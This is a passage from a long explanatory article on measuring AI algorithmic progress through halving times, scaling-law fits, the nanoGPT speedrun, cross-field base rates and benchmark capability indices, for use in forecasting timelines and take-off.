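# Measuring AI algorithmic progress by experiment and using the results in forecasts

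## What algorithmic progress is and what a forecaster needs to know about it

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI that comes from new model designs, better training procedures and, in many authors' usage, better training data, rather than from more computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, prefers the name "software progress" because data may account for much of the gain. Developers also improve AI by training larger models on more chips, and for a forecaster the two routes are close substitutes. If new methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability, a developer gains about as much as from doubling its computing power.

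Two models from the summer of 2025 illustrate the idea: xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single capability scale. Grok 4 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a small gap given that GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60. Yet GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI focused on post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial run through a large body of text, and applied it to a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

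### Compute, loss and efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) approximates pre-training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor is six because, for every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training procedure works out the correction. A model with ten billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP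 to pre-train.

Loss is the error that pre-training reduces. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model, data or compute grows. Ho and colleagues start from the form that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

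L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with N is the error from the model's finite size, and the term with D is the error from finite data. Researchers fit the constants a, b, α and β to results. Because of the exponents, reducing these errors takes large increases in model size and data. If α were one third, halving the error from model size would take eight times as many parameters.

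A law of this kind describes one recipe: one architecture, one training procedure, one sort of data. Algorithmic progress changes the recipe so that the same loss needs less compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency accordingly, as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. Their simplest illustration uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency at that level rose 700-fold. (Time can stand in for FLOP only while the hardware stays the same.)

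Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a developer uses four times as much compute as a year ago, with methods that are 2.8 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown about elevenfold. Ho and colleagues model "effective parameters" and "effective data" as each growing exponentially with the calendar date. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of those two rates. As a made-up example, if better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

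Some comparisons hold compute equal and look at the difference in scores. Epoch AI compared gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, with GPT-3 from 2020. Both used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Converting that difference into an efficiency gain requires an estimate of how much extra compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the new score. Epoch AI based its estimate on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models, and got an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The accuracy of this figure depends on how well that relationship predicts the old recipe's scores at higher compute.

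### From halving times to yearly factors

Researchers often report algorithmic progress as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of F = 2^(12/h), so h = 12 × ln 2 / ln F. A threefold yearly gain is therefore a halving time of about 7.6 months, and a tenfold gain is about 3.6 months. Because the gains compound, a small difference in h can make a large difference to a forecast several years out.

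| Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8× | about 33,000× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 180× |
| 12 months | 2× | 32× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | about 13× |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved every eight months up to 2023. For image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained open-source models and found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is 1.7 times a year, or a halving time of a little over 15 months. The 700-fold gain at GPT-2's level of loss is about 2.5 times a year, or a halving time of roughly nine months.

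The same arithmetic goes wrong over short intervals. A fivefold saving in the month between Grok 4 and GPT-5 would annualise to 5¹², or about 244 million times a year, and Ho and colleagues use the pair in their benchmark study to warn against this. Companies differ in skill at any given moment, so when one company's model is more efficient than a rival's, the gap may have existed for a year, or the rival may have chosen to use compute carelessly to release its model sooner.

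### Two meanings of "steep"

People who call algorithmic progress steep may mean that efficiency rises a lot per year or a lot per unit of research effort. Either can be true without the other.

In a hypothetical field A, efficiency doubles twice a year while research effort doubles four times a year, so each doubling of effort yields half a doubling of efficiency. In field B, efficiency grows by half a doubling a year and research effort by a quarter of a doubling, so each doubling of effort yields two doublings of efficiency. A is progressing faster per year, but B would probably make much more progress than A if funding froze in both fields, or if both suddenly had ten times as many researchers.

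Forecasters use the yearly rate to estimate timelines, meaning when a given capability will arrive. They add it to the expected growth of training compute and estimate when effective compute will pass the amount that the capability seems to need. An error in the rate can move the date a long way. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model originally gave a median date of around 2050 for transformative AI. Epoch AI relays the writer Scott Alexander's judgement that this may have been more than a decade too late because she had underestimated algorithmic progress.

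Forecasts of take-off, meaning how fast AI progresses once AI does most AI research, depend on the return on research effort. The supply of research effort could increase sharply at that point, so past progress per calendar year, which was achieved with human staff at human wages, is no longer the right guide.

### What a trend line leaves out

Over the past decade, nearly everything that could drive AI progress grew at once. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute in training runs has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, total staff at the leading companies grew 2 to 3 times a year over 2023–2025, and the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. Companies also spent heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, has passed a billion dollars in revenue, according to Epoch AI. A trend line fitted to AI progress over this period captures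 the combined effect of all these inputs. It works well for prediction as long as they keep growing in step, but it can't be used to estimate how much progress would remain if one of them stopped growing.

Power, capital or chip supply could hold back growth in training compute. When Ho and colleagues published their 2024 estimate, Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, commented on MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* that compute would account for most progress while budgets kept growing at least fourfold a year, and that algorithms could account for the majority if investment slowed. He treats algorithmic progress as independent of growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that. Suppose a new design saves a factor of two at 10²² FLOP and a factor of ten at 10²⁴. A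 company that adopts it and then only trains larger models will show rising efficiency year after year without inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues think that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured gains. If they are right, a freeze in training compute would also slow algorithmic progress considerably, just when forecasters began to rely on it.

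Historical data cannot show what would have happened if AI developers had made different choices. For example, Epoch AI notes that past releases do not reveal how OpenAI would have fared if it had scaled GPT-4 up tenfold with the techniques of its day. Experimenters can test such counterfactuals directly by training one model with an innovation and one without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. They can then repeat the comparison with larger training runs to see whether the saving changes. A company could study research effort in a similar way by giving some teams extra staff and others extra compute for trial runs, then comparing what they find.

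Cost seriously limits experiments. The published ones use models that are tiny by the standards of the leading companies, and extrapolating from them to frontier scale is quite uncertain. Trend lines, by contrast, come from the real systems that forecasters care about. A forecaster therefore wants both kinds of evidence, and should worry when they disagree.

### Time horizons and take-off

Most people can learn little from loss and FLOP about what a system can do, so forecasters often translate them into a task time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is measured by the time a skilled human needs, not by how long the model runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure on software tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled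 person two hours. The measure tracks broader scores fairly well. In the benchmark study, Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. At the pace they measured for leading models, the conversion implies that the horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 a year, or doubles roughly every four months. Compute, methods and data all contribute to that growth, so a doubling of the horizon is not a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

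Take-off concerns a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. But discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues consider how much a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of new improvements, counting the help from the more capable AI, when human researchers and compute are held fixed. If the flow rises by less than 1 percent, growth slows and the take-off ends. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate. If it rises by more than 1 percent, growth speeds up with no added outside input, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

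On this account, full automation of AI research might not accelerate progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, or if some input that AI cannot supply, such as compute for experiments, limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues therefore disagree with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. The response could also change over time, with growth speeding up for a while and then stalling once the work that AI does well is no longer what limits progress.

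### The four numbers

A forecaster therefore needs four quantities. One is the rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. A reported rate means little unless its source states the level of capability and whether the rate includes gains from better data and post-training.

A forecaster also needs to know how much of the rate of algorithmic progress would remain if training runs stopped growing. Suppose the rate is threefold a year and larger training runs account for half of it in logarithmic terms. Without compute growth, the rate would be 1.7-fold a year, and the halving time would rise from under 8 months to about 15.

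The third quantity is the return on research input, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In the simplest models of take-off, the critical value is 1, and Epoch AI notes that published estimates fall on both sides of it. Estimates of the return also depend on the first two quantities. An estimate will be too low if the rate of progress used is too low, and too high if gains from larger training runs are attributed to research.

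The last item is AI's own contribution, usually expressed as uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the output of research labour. Uplift on one task, such as writing code, overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research also depends on compute for experiments. Uplift also changes with every new model, so estimates soon go out of date. Cunningham and colleagues consider the response of research effort to AI capability the hardest term in their calculation to measure, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

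## Estimating the historical rate from past models

The cheapest way to get a base rate for algorithmic progress is to look at models that people have already trained. A researcher chooses a test that has stayed roughly the same for years and collects the date, training compute and score of each model with a published result on it. To get a halving time, the researcher can fix a score, find the least training compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. Another method is to fit a formula that predicts the score from compute and date, then calculate how much extra compute would have improved the score as much as a year of new methods did. Fixing a score takes few assumptions but leaves few data points, because most models don't score close to any particular value. Fitting a formula uses all the models, but the estimate may be wrong if the formula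 is a poor fit.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared how much compute different models needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses 79.1 percent of the time. They retrained later designs from open-source code and calculated the compute for each by multiplying the FLOP per image by the number of images in one pass through the training set and the number of passes needed. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, two versions of ShuffleNet needed 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less. EfficientNet got a factor of 22 from needing fewer passes and a factor of 2 from using less compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months.

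Small choices change this figure. AlexNet had reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would be 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that shrinks the adjustments made to a model during training. Before smoothing, many models reached the target at exactly the 31st pass, when the schedule cut the size of the adjustments tenfold. Smoothing often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4, equal to 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate they estimated.

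The halving time depends more on the choice of task. It was 17 months at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier, but 6 months in machine translation. There, the transformer (the design behind most current language models) matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute.

Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress because it starts with AlexNet. No earlier model had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and scaling up an older design to match it might have taken a hundred times as much compute or more. A fixed-score series leaves out this gain because it measures only catch-up progress, which is reaching an old capability with less compute, and not frontier progress, which is reaching a new one.

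*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used the same image test but fitted a formula based on scaling laws. It found a halving time of nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. The other study's estimate of sixteen months is well inside that interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But their central estimates lead to very different five-year forecasts, about 100-fold progress at nine months and 13-fold at sixteen.

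### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the formula approach to language models in a 2024 study, which is the starting point for most later discussion of the historical rate. They collected perplexity scores for over 400 models on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, or Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of English text. The scores came from about 200 papers and from their own evaluations of 25 models. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 represents about as much uncertainty about the next token as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. For 231 models, they had all the data the formula needs: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. They used at most three models from any one paper because models from the same group tend to err in the same direction.

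Their formula adds the date to the scaling law:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants A and B can differ between tests. p and q measure how fast each part of the error shrinks per year when the model and the dataset stay the same size. Ho and colleagues dropped the scaling law's constant E because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. When they included it, the estimated halving time was 5.4 months instead of 6.1.

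To get from this formula to a halving time, notice that shrinking the second term by e^(−q) does the same as multiplying D by e^(q/β). So one year of progress is worth a factor of e^(q/β) in data and, by the same argument, e^(p/α) in parameters. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the yearly gain in effective compute is

F = e^(p/α + q/β)

The published fit has α = 0.083, p = −0.001, β = 0.030 and q = 0.038. The exponent is therefore −0.012 + 1.267, or about 1.25, which makes F about 3.5 and the halving time 6.6 months. The published median of 6.1 months differs because it is the middle result from refitting the formula to 100 random resamplings of the data.

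Nearly all of the gain comes from q/β, and β is small and imprecisely estimated, with a 90 percent interval from 0.020 to 0.050. If the other estimates stayed fixed, the halving time would be 4.4 months at the low end and 11 months at the high end. A real refit would change the other estimates too, so this somewhat exaggerates the range of halving times. The fitted loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law has an exponent of about −0.3. Ho and colleagues think the reason may be that about 80 percent of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the competing scaling laws have similar slopes.

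They also tried about 90 versions of the formula, using 15 structures with six settings each. They tested each version by leaving out one model, fitting the formula to the rest, predicting the missing score, and repeating this for every model. The version they preferred explained about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out scores. Versions with quite different assumptions, such as scaling exponents that change over time, explained 88 to 91 percent, so the data provide little evidence about which formula is right.

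### Why the interval changed

The study has two versions, and both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months. The first version, from March 2024, has a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version, published later that year, has a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. A 90 percent interval should be narrower than a 95 percent interval from the same analysis, so something besides the confidence level must have changed.

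| Halving time in months | March 2024, 95% interval | Conference, 95% interval | Conference, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) |

Most of the change comes from quoting a different row in the abstract. The March abstract gave the estimate from the preferred formula alone, so its interval left out the uncertainty about which formula to use. The conference abstract gave the combined estimate. Ho and colleagues also changed how they combine formulas. At first they pooled the ten best pairs of formula and setting, which could include the same formula several times. Later they took the best setting for each distinct formula, which widened the spread. They also corrected errors in their data, which contributed to the drop in the preferred formula's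 estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months.

The wider interval is more appropriate for forecasting, because forecasters don't know which formula is right either. It runs from a 1.4-fold to about a 130-fold improvement per year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast end, with good reason, but the slow end is plausible. It implies that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 22.5 months, about the pace that people associate with computer hardware.

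### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues apply their rate to 2014 to 2023 and conclude that better algorithms were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Over nine years, that is 3.0 times a year, or a halving time of 7.5 months, which matches their combined estimate. The dataset begins in 2012, but the total starts in 2014 because that is the year of the earliest model whose training compute they know. Spreading the 22,000 over eleven years by mistake would give about 2.5 times a year and a halving time of about nine months.

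The total gain is much less certain than the rate because errors compound. Over the same nine years, a halving time of 6.1 months would give a gain of about 210,000-fold, 8.4 months about 7,400-fold, and 22.5 months 28-fold. Ho and colleagues also did not find a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two models in their data. They think this is partly because early researchers rarely trained language models with large amounts of compute, so there is no old high-compute model to compare with a new low-compute one. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one. Gundlach and colleagues have since tried to reconstruct the total by experiment.

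### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Ho and colleagues set the 22,000-fold gain beside growth in physical compute, which they put at about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute. (They cite a doubling every six months or so, which over nine years gives only about 260,000-fold if taken literally. Compute's share would then be 56 percent.)

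They also estimated how much each factor contributed to lower perplexity, but the answer depends on the order in which the factors are added. Suppose scaling alone would cut perplexity from 100 to 50, better algorithms alone would cut it to 80, and both together would cut it to 40. If scaling comes first, it accounts for 50 points and algorithms for 10. If algorithms come first, they account for 20 points and scaling for 40. A Shapley value, a tool from cooperative game theory, is a factor's average contribution over all possible orders. Here it is 45 points for scaling and 15 for algorithms, or 75 and 25 percent of the total.

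Ho and colleagues estimate that more parameters account for about 50 percent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, more data for 26 percent, and better use of data for 24 percent. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, better use of data accounts for only 7 percent. Across all the pairs of models they examined, scaling accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. Epoch AI notes that "scaling" here includes larger training datasets as well as more compute.

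Ho and colleagues compared the years before and after 2018 and found no clear increase in the halving time, so their results don't show that algorithmic progress slowed. Algorithms' share of total progress fell because compute budgets began growing much faster around then.

### What weakens the estimate

The tests are old, and researchers have changed how they run them. In Ho and colleagues' fit, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10 percent, and several evaluation details matter at least that much. In one case, cleaning up WikiText's odd formatting before scoring a model lowered perplexity by about 10 percent. Another group trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a mix that included Wikipedia and other high-quality text, and its WikiText perplexity fell from 8.27 to 5.59 with no increase in the amount of data. Newer models can also read longer passages, which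 Ho and colleagues estimate reduces loss by 10 to 60 percent as much as all algorithmic progress does. Random differences of this kind would only add noise, but the measured rate would be too high if later researchers tended to use more favourable settings.

About 13 percent of the models in the dataset had trained on the test text as well as the training text. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula without these models, the halving time was 5.7 months, so this contamination doesn't seem to explain much of the measured progress.

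How one counts training data matters more. The main analysis uses the size of the dataset and ignores repeated passes through it. If D is instead the total number of tokens the model processed, the median halving time is 3.0 months. If Ho and colleagues also assume a single pass wherever a paper doesn't report how many it used, the median is 1.7 months, and the 95 percent interval includes negative values, so the data are consistent with no progress.

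Estimated progress is slower when the target score is fixed. Ho and colleagues found halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months for models that matched two older ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi. In their first version, the same method gave 14.9 months for Megatron-LM and 5.9 months for GPT-2, a 2.5-fold difference from the choice of target alone. They don't rely on these figures because few later models come close to any one target, but it is concerning that both of the newer halving times are longer than either central estimate in the conference version.

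The estimated rate can also depend on the starting date. Ho and colleagues split their data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the halving times before and after each split. The 2017 split showed a large speed-up, and the others showed little change. This isn't good evidence of a sudden acceleration, because a real one should also show up at neighbouring dates. However, their test was too weak to rule out a small acceleration.

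They also estimated that the transformer was equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, this is about 23 percent of the total gain, or nearly two years of progress. They warn that a fit of this kind can't reliably measure single innovations.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

Many of these problems disappear when the target and the hardware stay fixed. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. In the main track, entrants start from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and must reach a loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 chips (METR, 2026). From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records, each with its code. A second track uses a larger starting model and a target of 2.92.

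*Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that training time on the main track fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over that period, a 31-fold gain. In June 2026, the link-collecting site Backlist (2026) carried a post by Yiping Wang reporting that Recursive_SI had cut the time further, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. The total gain is therefore 35-fold in about 25 months, a halving time of 4.9 months.

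Most of that gain came early. A reader's comment on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls a 15-fold improvement in about the first eight months, after which people thought the contest had run out of ideas. It hadn't, but it did slow down:

| Period | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 months | 15× | about 2 months |
| Following 17 months | 2.3× | about 14 months |
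| Whole period | 35× | about 5 months |

Early progress was probably fast because entrants were applying other people's published methods to an untuned baseline. A forecaster in early 2025 who extrapolated from the first eight months would have expected a record of about half a second by June 2026. The actual record was over 130 times as long.

The contest measures time, and a faster program can save time without using fewer FLOP. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, another LessWrong post, used AI coding tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that FLOP fell about as fast as training time. But engineering matters over shorter periods. The post on the 20 percent drop gives rough savings for each change, which add up to about 19 seconds from machine-learning ideas and 9 seconds from engineering. The engineering changes included loading data in the background and using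 a faster routine for attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to one another.

METR lists other limits. The public record contains only ideas that worked, so we can't tell from it how many attempts each improvement took. Pre-training is only one part of AI development, and training a model with 124 million parameters on eight chips may have little in common with training one with over 100 billion on many thousands. At least one idea has carried over to large models. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that first appeared in the contest's third record. Still, every entrant is optimising for one loss on one machine, and some of the savings surely apply only to that setup.

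### Algorithmic gains in other fields

Progress in other software can help a forecaster judge whether AI's recent pace is normal. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined programs for logic puzzles known as SAT problems, chess and Go, physics simulation, factoring, mixed-integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers) and some forms of machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and they usually came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. If hardware speed doubles every two years and the gains are compared in doublings, this implies a halving time of two to four years.

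Grace called her own estimates "optimistic". People are more likely to notice problems that are improving quickly and to have good measurements for them, and the researchers who publish the data may want to show progress. Mixed-integer programming is an example. Hernandez and Brown report that solvers got twice as fast every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems, but the chief executive of a company that sells a solver designed the benchmark and did the analysis. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, says that it noticed the problem because performance had improved, and that progress on other optimisation problems has been less consistent.

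A later comparison found much slower gains. According to the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper, Koch and colleagues tested solvers from 2020 against solvers from around 2001 and found that algorithms had improved 50-fold for mixed-integer programming and 9-fold for linear programming, a simpler kind of problem. These gains correspond to halving times of about 40 and 72 months. But an average speed-up on solvable problems leaves out the many problems that the old solvers could not finish in a day and the new ones solved in a couple of minutes.

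To separate software progress from hardware progress in SAT solving, Fichte and colleagues ran 2019 solvers on computers from 1999, and early-2000s solvers on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to progress over the 20 years.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Thompson and Sherry, 2022) is the broadest survey, covering over 100 families of algorithms. Thompson and Sherry used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers because they thought earlier claims relied on poor data or narrow problems. Ho and colleagues report that 30 to 43 percent of these families improved faster than hardware on problems with a million elements, while many others did not improve at all. AI's halving time of months is therefore short compared with that of the typical algorithm, though algorithms for other well-funded optimisation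 problems have improved almost as fast for long periods.

### How often one advance produces a jump

A halving time assumes fairly smooth progress, but a single discovery could bring as much progress as many years of the trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for such jumps in 37 technological trends, measuring each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain. For example, in the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic, AI Impacts (2015) counts the first non-stop flight, in a First World War bomber, as a jump of 351 years, and the first intercontinental missile as a jump of about 500. Across the 37 trends, Grace found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress, and five more that added between ten and a hundred years.

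These counts overstate how often jumps happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers first looked for likely examples of jumps, such as the cotton gin, and then found data about them. They also paid people for suggestions. If each of the 37 trends covered a century, ten large jumps would average one every 370 years per trend, and the rate for randomly chosen technologies would be even lower.

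Others have argued for higher rates. The LessWrong discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities* includes a figure of 32 percent for the share of technologies with a big jump. A commenter involved in the AI Impacts work checked the eight technologies on the post's list that AI Impacts had also studied. Three had large jumps, which is 42 percent if one doubtful case is excluded. But the commenter thought the real rate was substantially lower, because these technologies had looked promising and because a broad category such as robotics counts as having a jump if any technology within it ever had one.

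This base rate is hard to apply to AI because it measures jumps in years of past progress, and each year represents a large gain when progress is fast. At a halving time of eight months, a ten-year jump would be a 33,000-fold gain in efficiency, and a hundred-year jump would be about 10⁴⁵-fold. The transformer's estimated 9.6-fold gain is far below the ten-year threshold. It's reasonable to conclude from AI Impacts' work that a 33,000-fold jump is very unlikely, but the work gives little reason to rule out a tenfold one. Language modelling had at least one advance of roughly that size between 2012 and 2023, which is more relevant here. One case is weak evidence, but a rate of about one a decade seems a better starting point than zero.

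### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The central estimates here differ by a factor of up to about six:

| Reference class | Halving time | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, fixed score | 16 months | Leaves out frontier progress |
| Image recognition, fitted formula | 9 months (4–25) | Wide interval |
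| Language models, combined formulas | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) | Old tests, uncertain formula |
| nanoGPT speedrun, after the first 8 months | 14 months | Very small models |
| Grace's six domains | about 24–48 months | Chosen partly for fast progress |

The best reference class depends on the forecast. Language models are the natural choice for forecasting pre-training progress over the next year or two, since they involve the same methods and similar research effort. Other fields should get more weight in a forecast spanning several decades, because few technologies keep up an unusual pace forever. Hernandez and Brown note that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and they think this growth was probably important for sustaining the rate of progress. If funding stopped growing, the forecaster might look for fields whose funding had levelled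 off.

Giving weight to several classes is usually better than picking one. Suppose a forecaster gives 60 percent weight to language models, with a halving time of 7.5 months, 20 percent to the later part of the speedrun, at 14 months, and 20 percent to Grace's fields, at 36 months. These correspond to 1.6, 0.86 and 0.33 doublings of efficiency a year. Their weighted average is 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3 a year, which gives a halving time of ten months. Averaging the halving times directly would give 14.5 months, because the long halving times of the slow classes would count for too much. The weights are judgements, but writing them down lets other people see how much the forecast depends on them.

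Before relying on any class, a forecaster should test how well it predicts data that were not used in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for newer measures of capability by fitting several curves, such as a straight line and one that bends upwards, and comparing their errors on held-out data. The same check would have shown that the speedrun's two-month halving time was a temporary burst. The forecaster should also consider who chose to report the data. METR (2026) noted in July that reports of AI systems improving well-known optimisation problems, including the speedrun, favour successes. Academic papers have the same bias, and Ho and colleagues gave priority to the best-scoring models when a paper contained ten or more.

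The language-model data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so even a good fit to them misses the gains from post-training that developers have come to rely on since then.

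## Estimating the recent rate from benchmark scores and prices

Loss on WikiText can stay the same while post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and work through a problem before answering. Researchers have therefore moved to benchmark scores, which reflect both pre-training and post-training and which developers publish for most new models.

But Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By then the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so scores no longer distinguish between them. Very hard benchmarks are no use for comparing weak models, since GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor, for example, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. To follow a trend for several years, researchers have to combine benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale.

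### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The links are models that have taken more than one of them. If models that score 90 percent on an old test usually score 20 percent on a new one, the new test is harder, and researchers can then compare a model that took only the old test with a model that took only the new one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

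score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. For example, WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models close to their shared difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it.

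Epoch AI estimates every C, d and s together, using only the scores and no information about release dates or compute. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, because a score near either end reveals little about how capable the model is. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave the top score, 166, to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. (Anthropic has an internal version, AECI, for its own models.)

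Critics object to the spacing of the ECI scale. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares ECI with IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the intervals and a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the index as less interpretable because it combines so many benchmarks. Estimating algorithmic progress by comparing the compute of two models with the same score requires only the ranking to be right, but fitting a line through the scores also requires the spacing to be right.

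### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Ho and colleagues fitted such a line in their benchmark study, using an earlier version of the scale. They assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, T:

C = k × ln T + Q

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and Q is the quality of the recipe. Better methods or better data raise Q.

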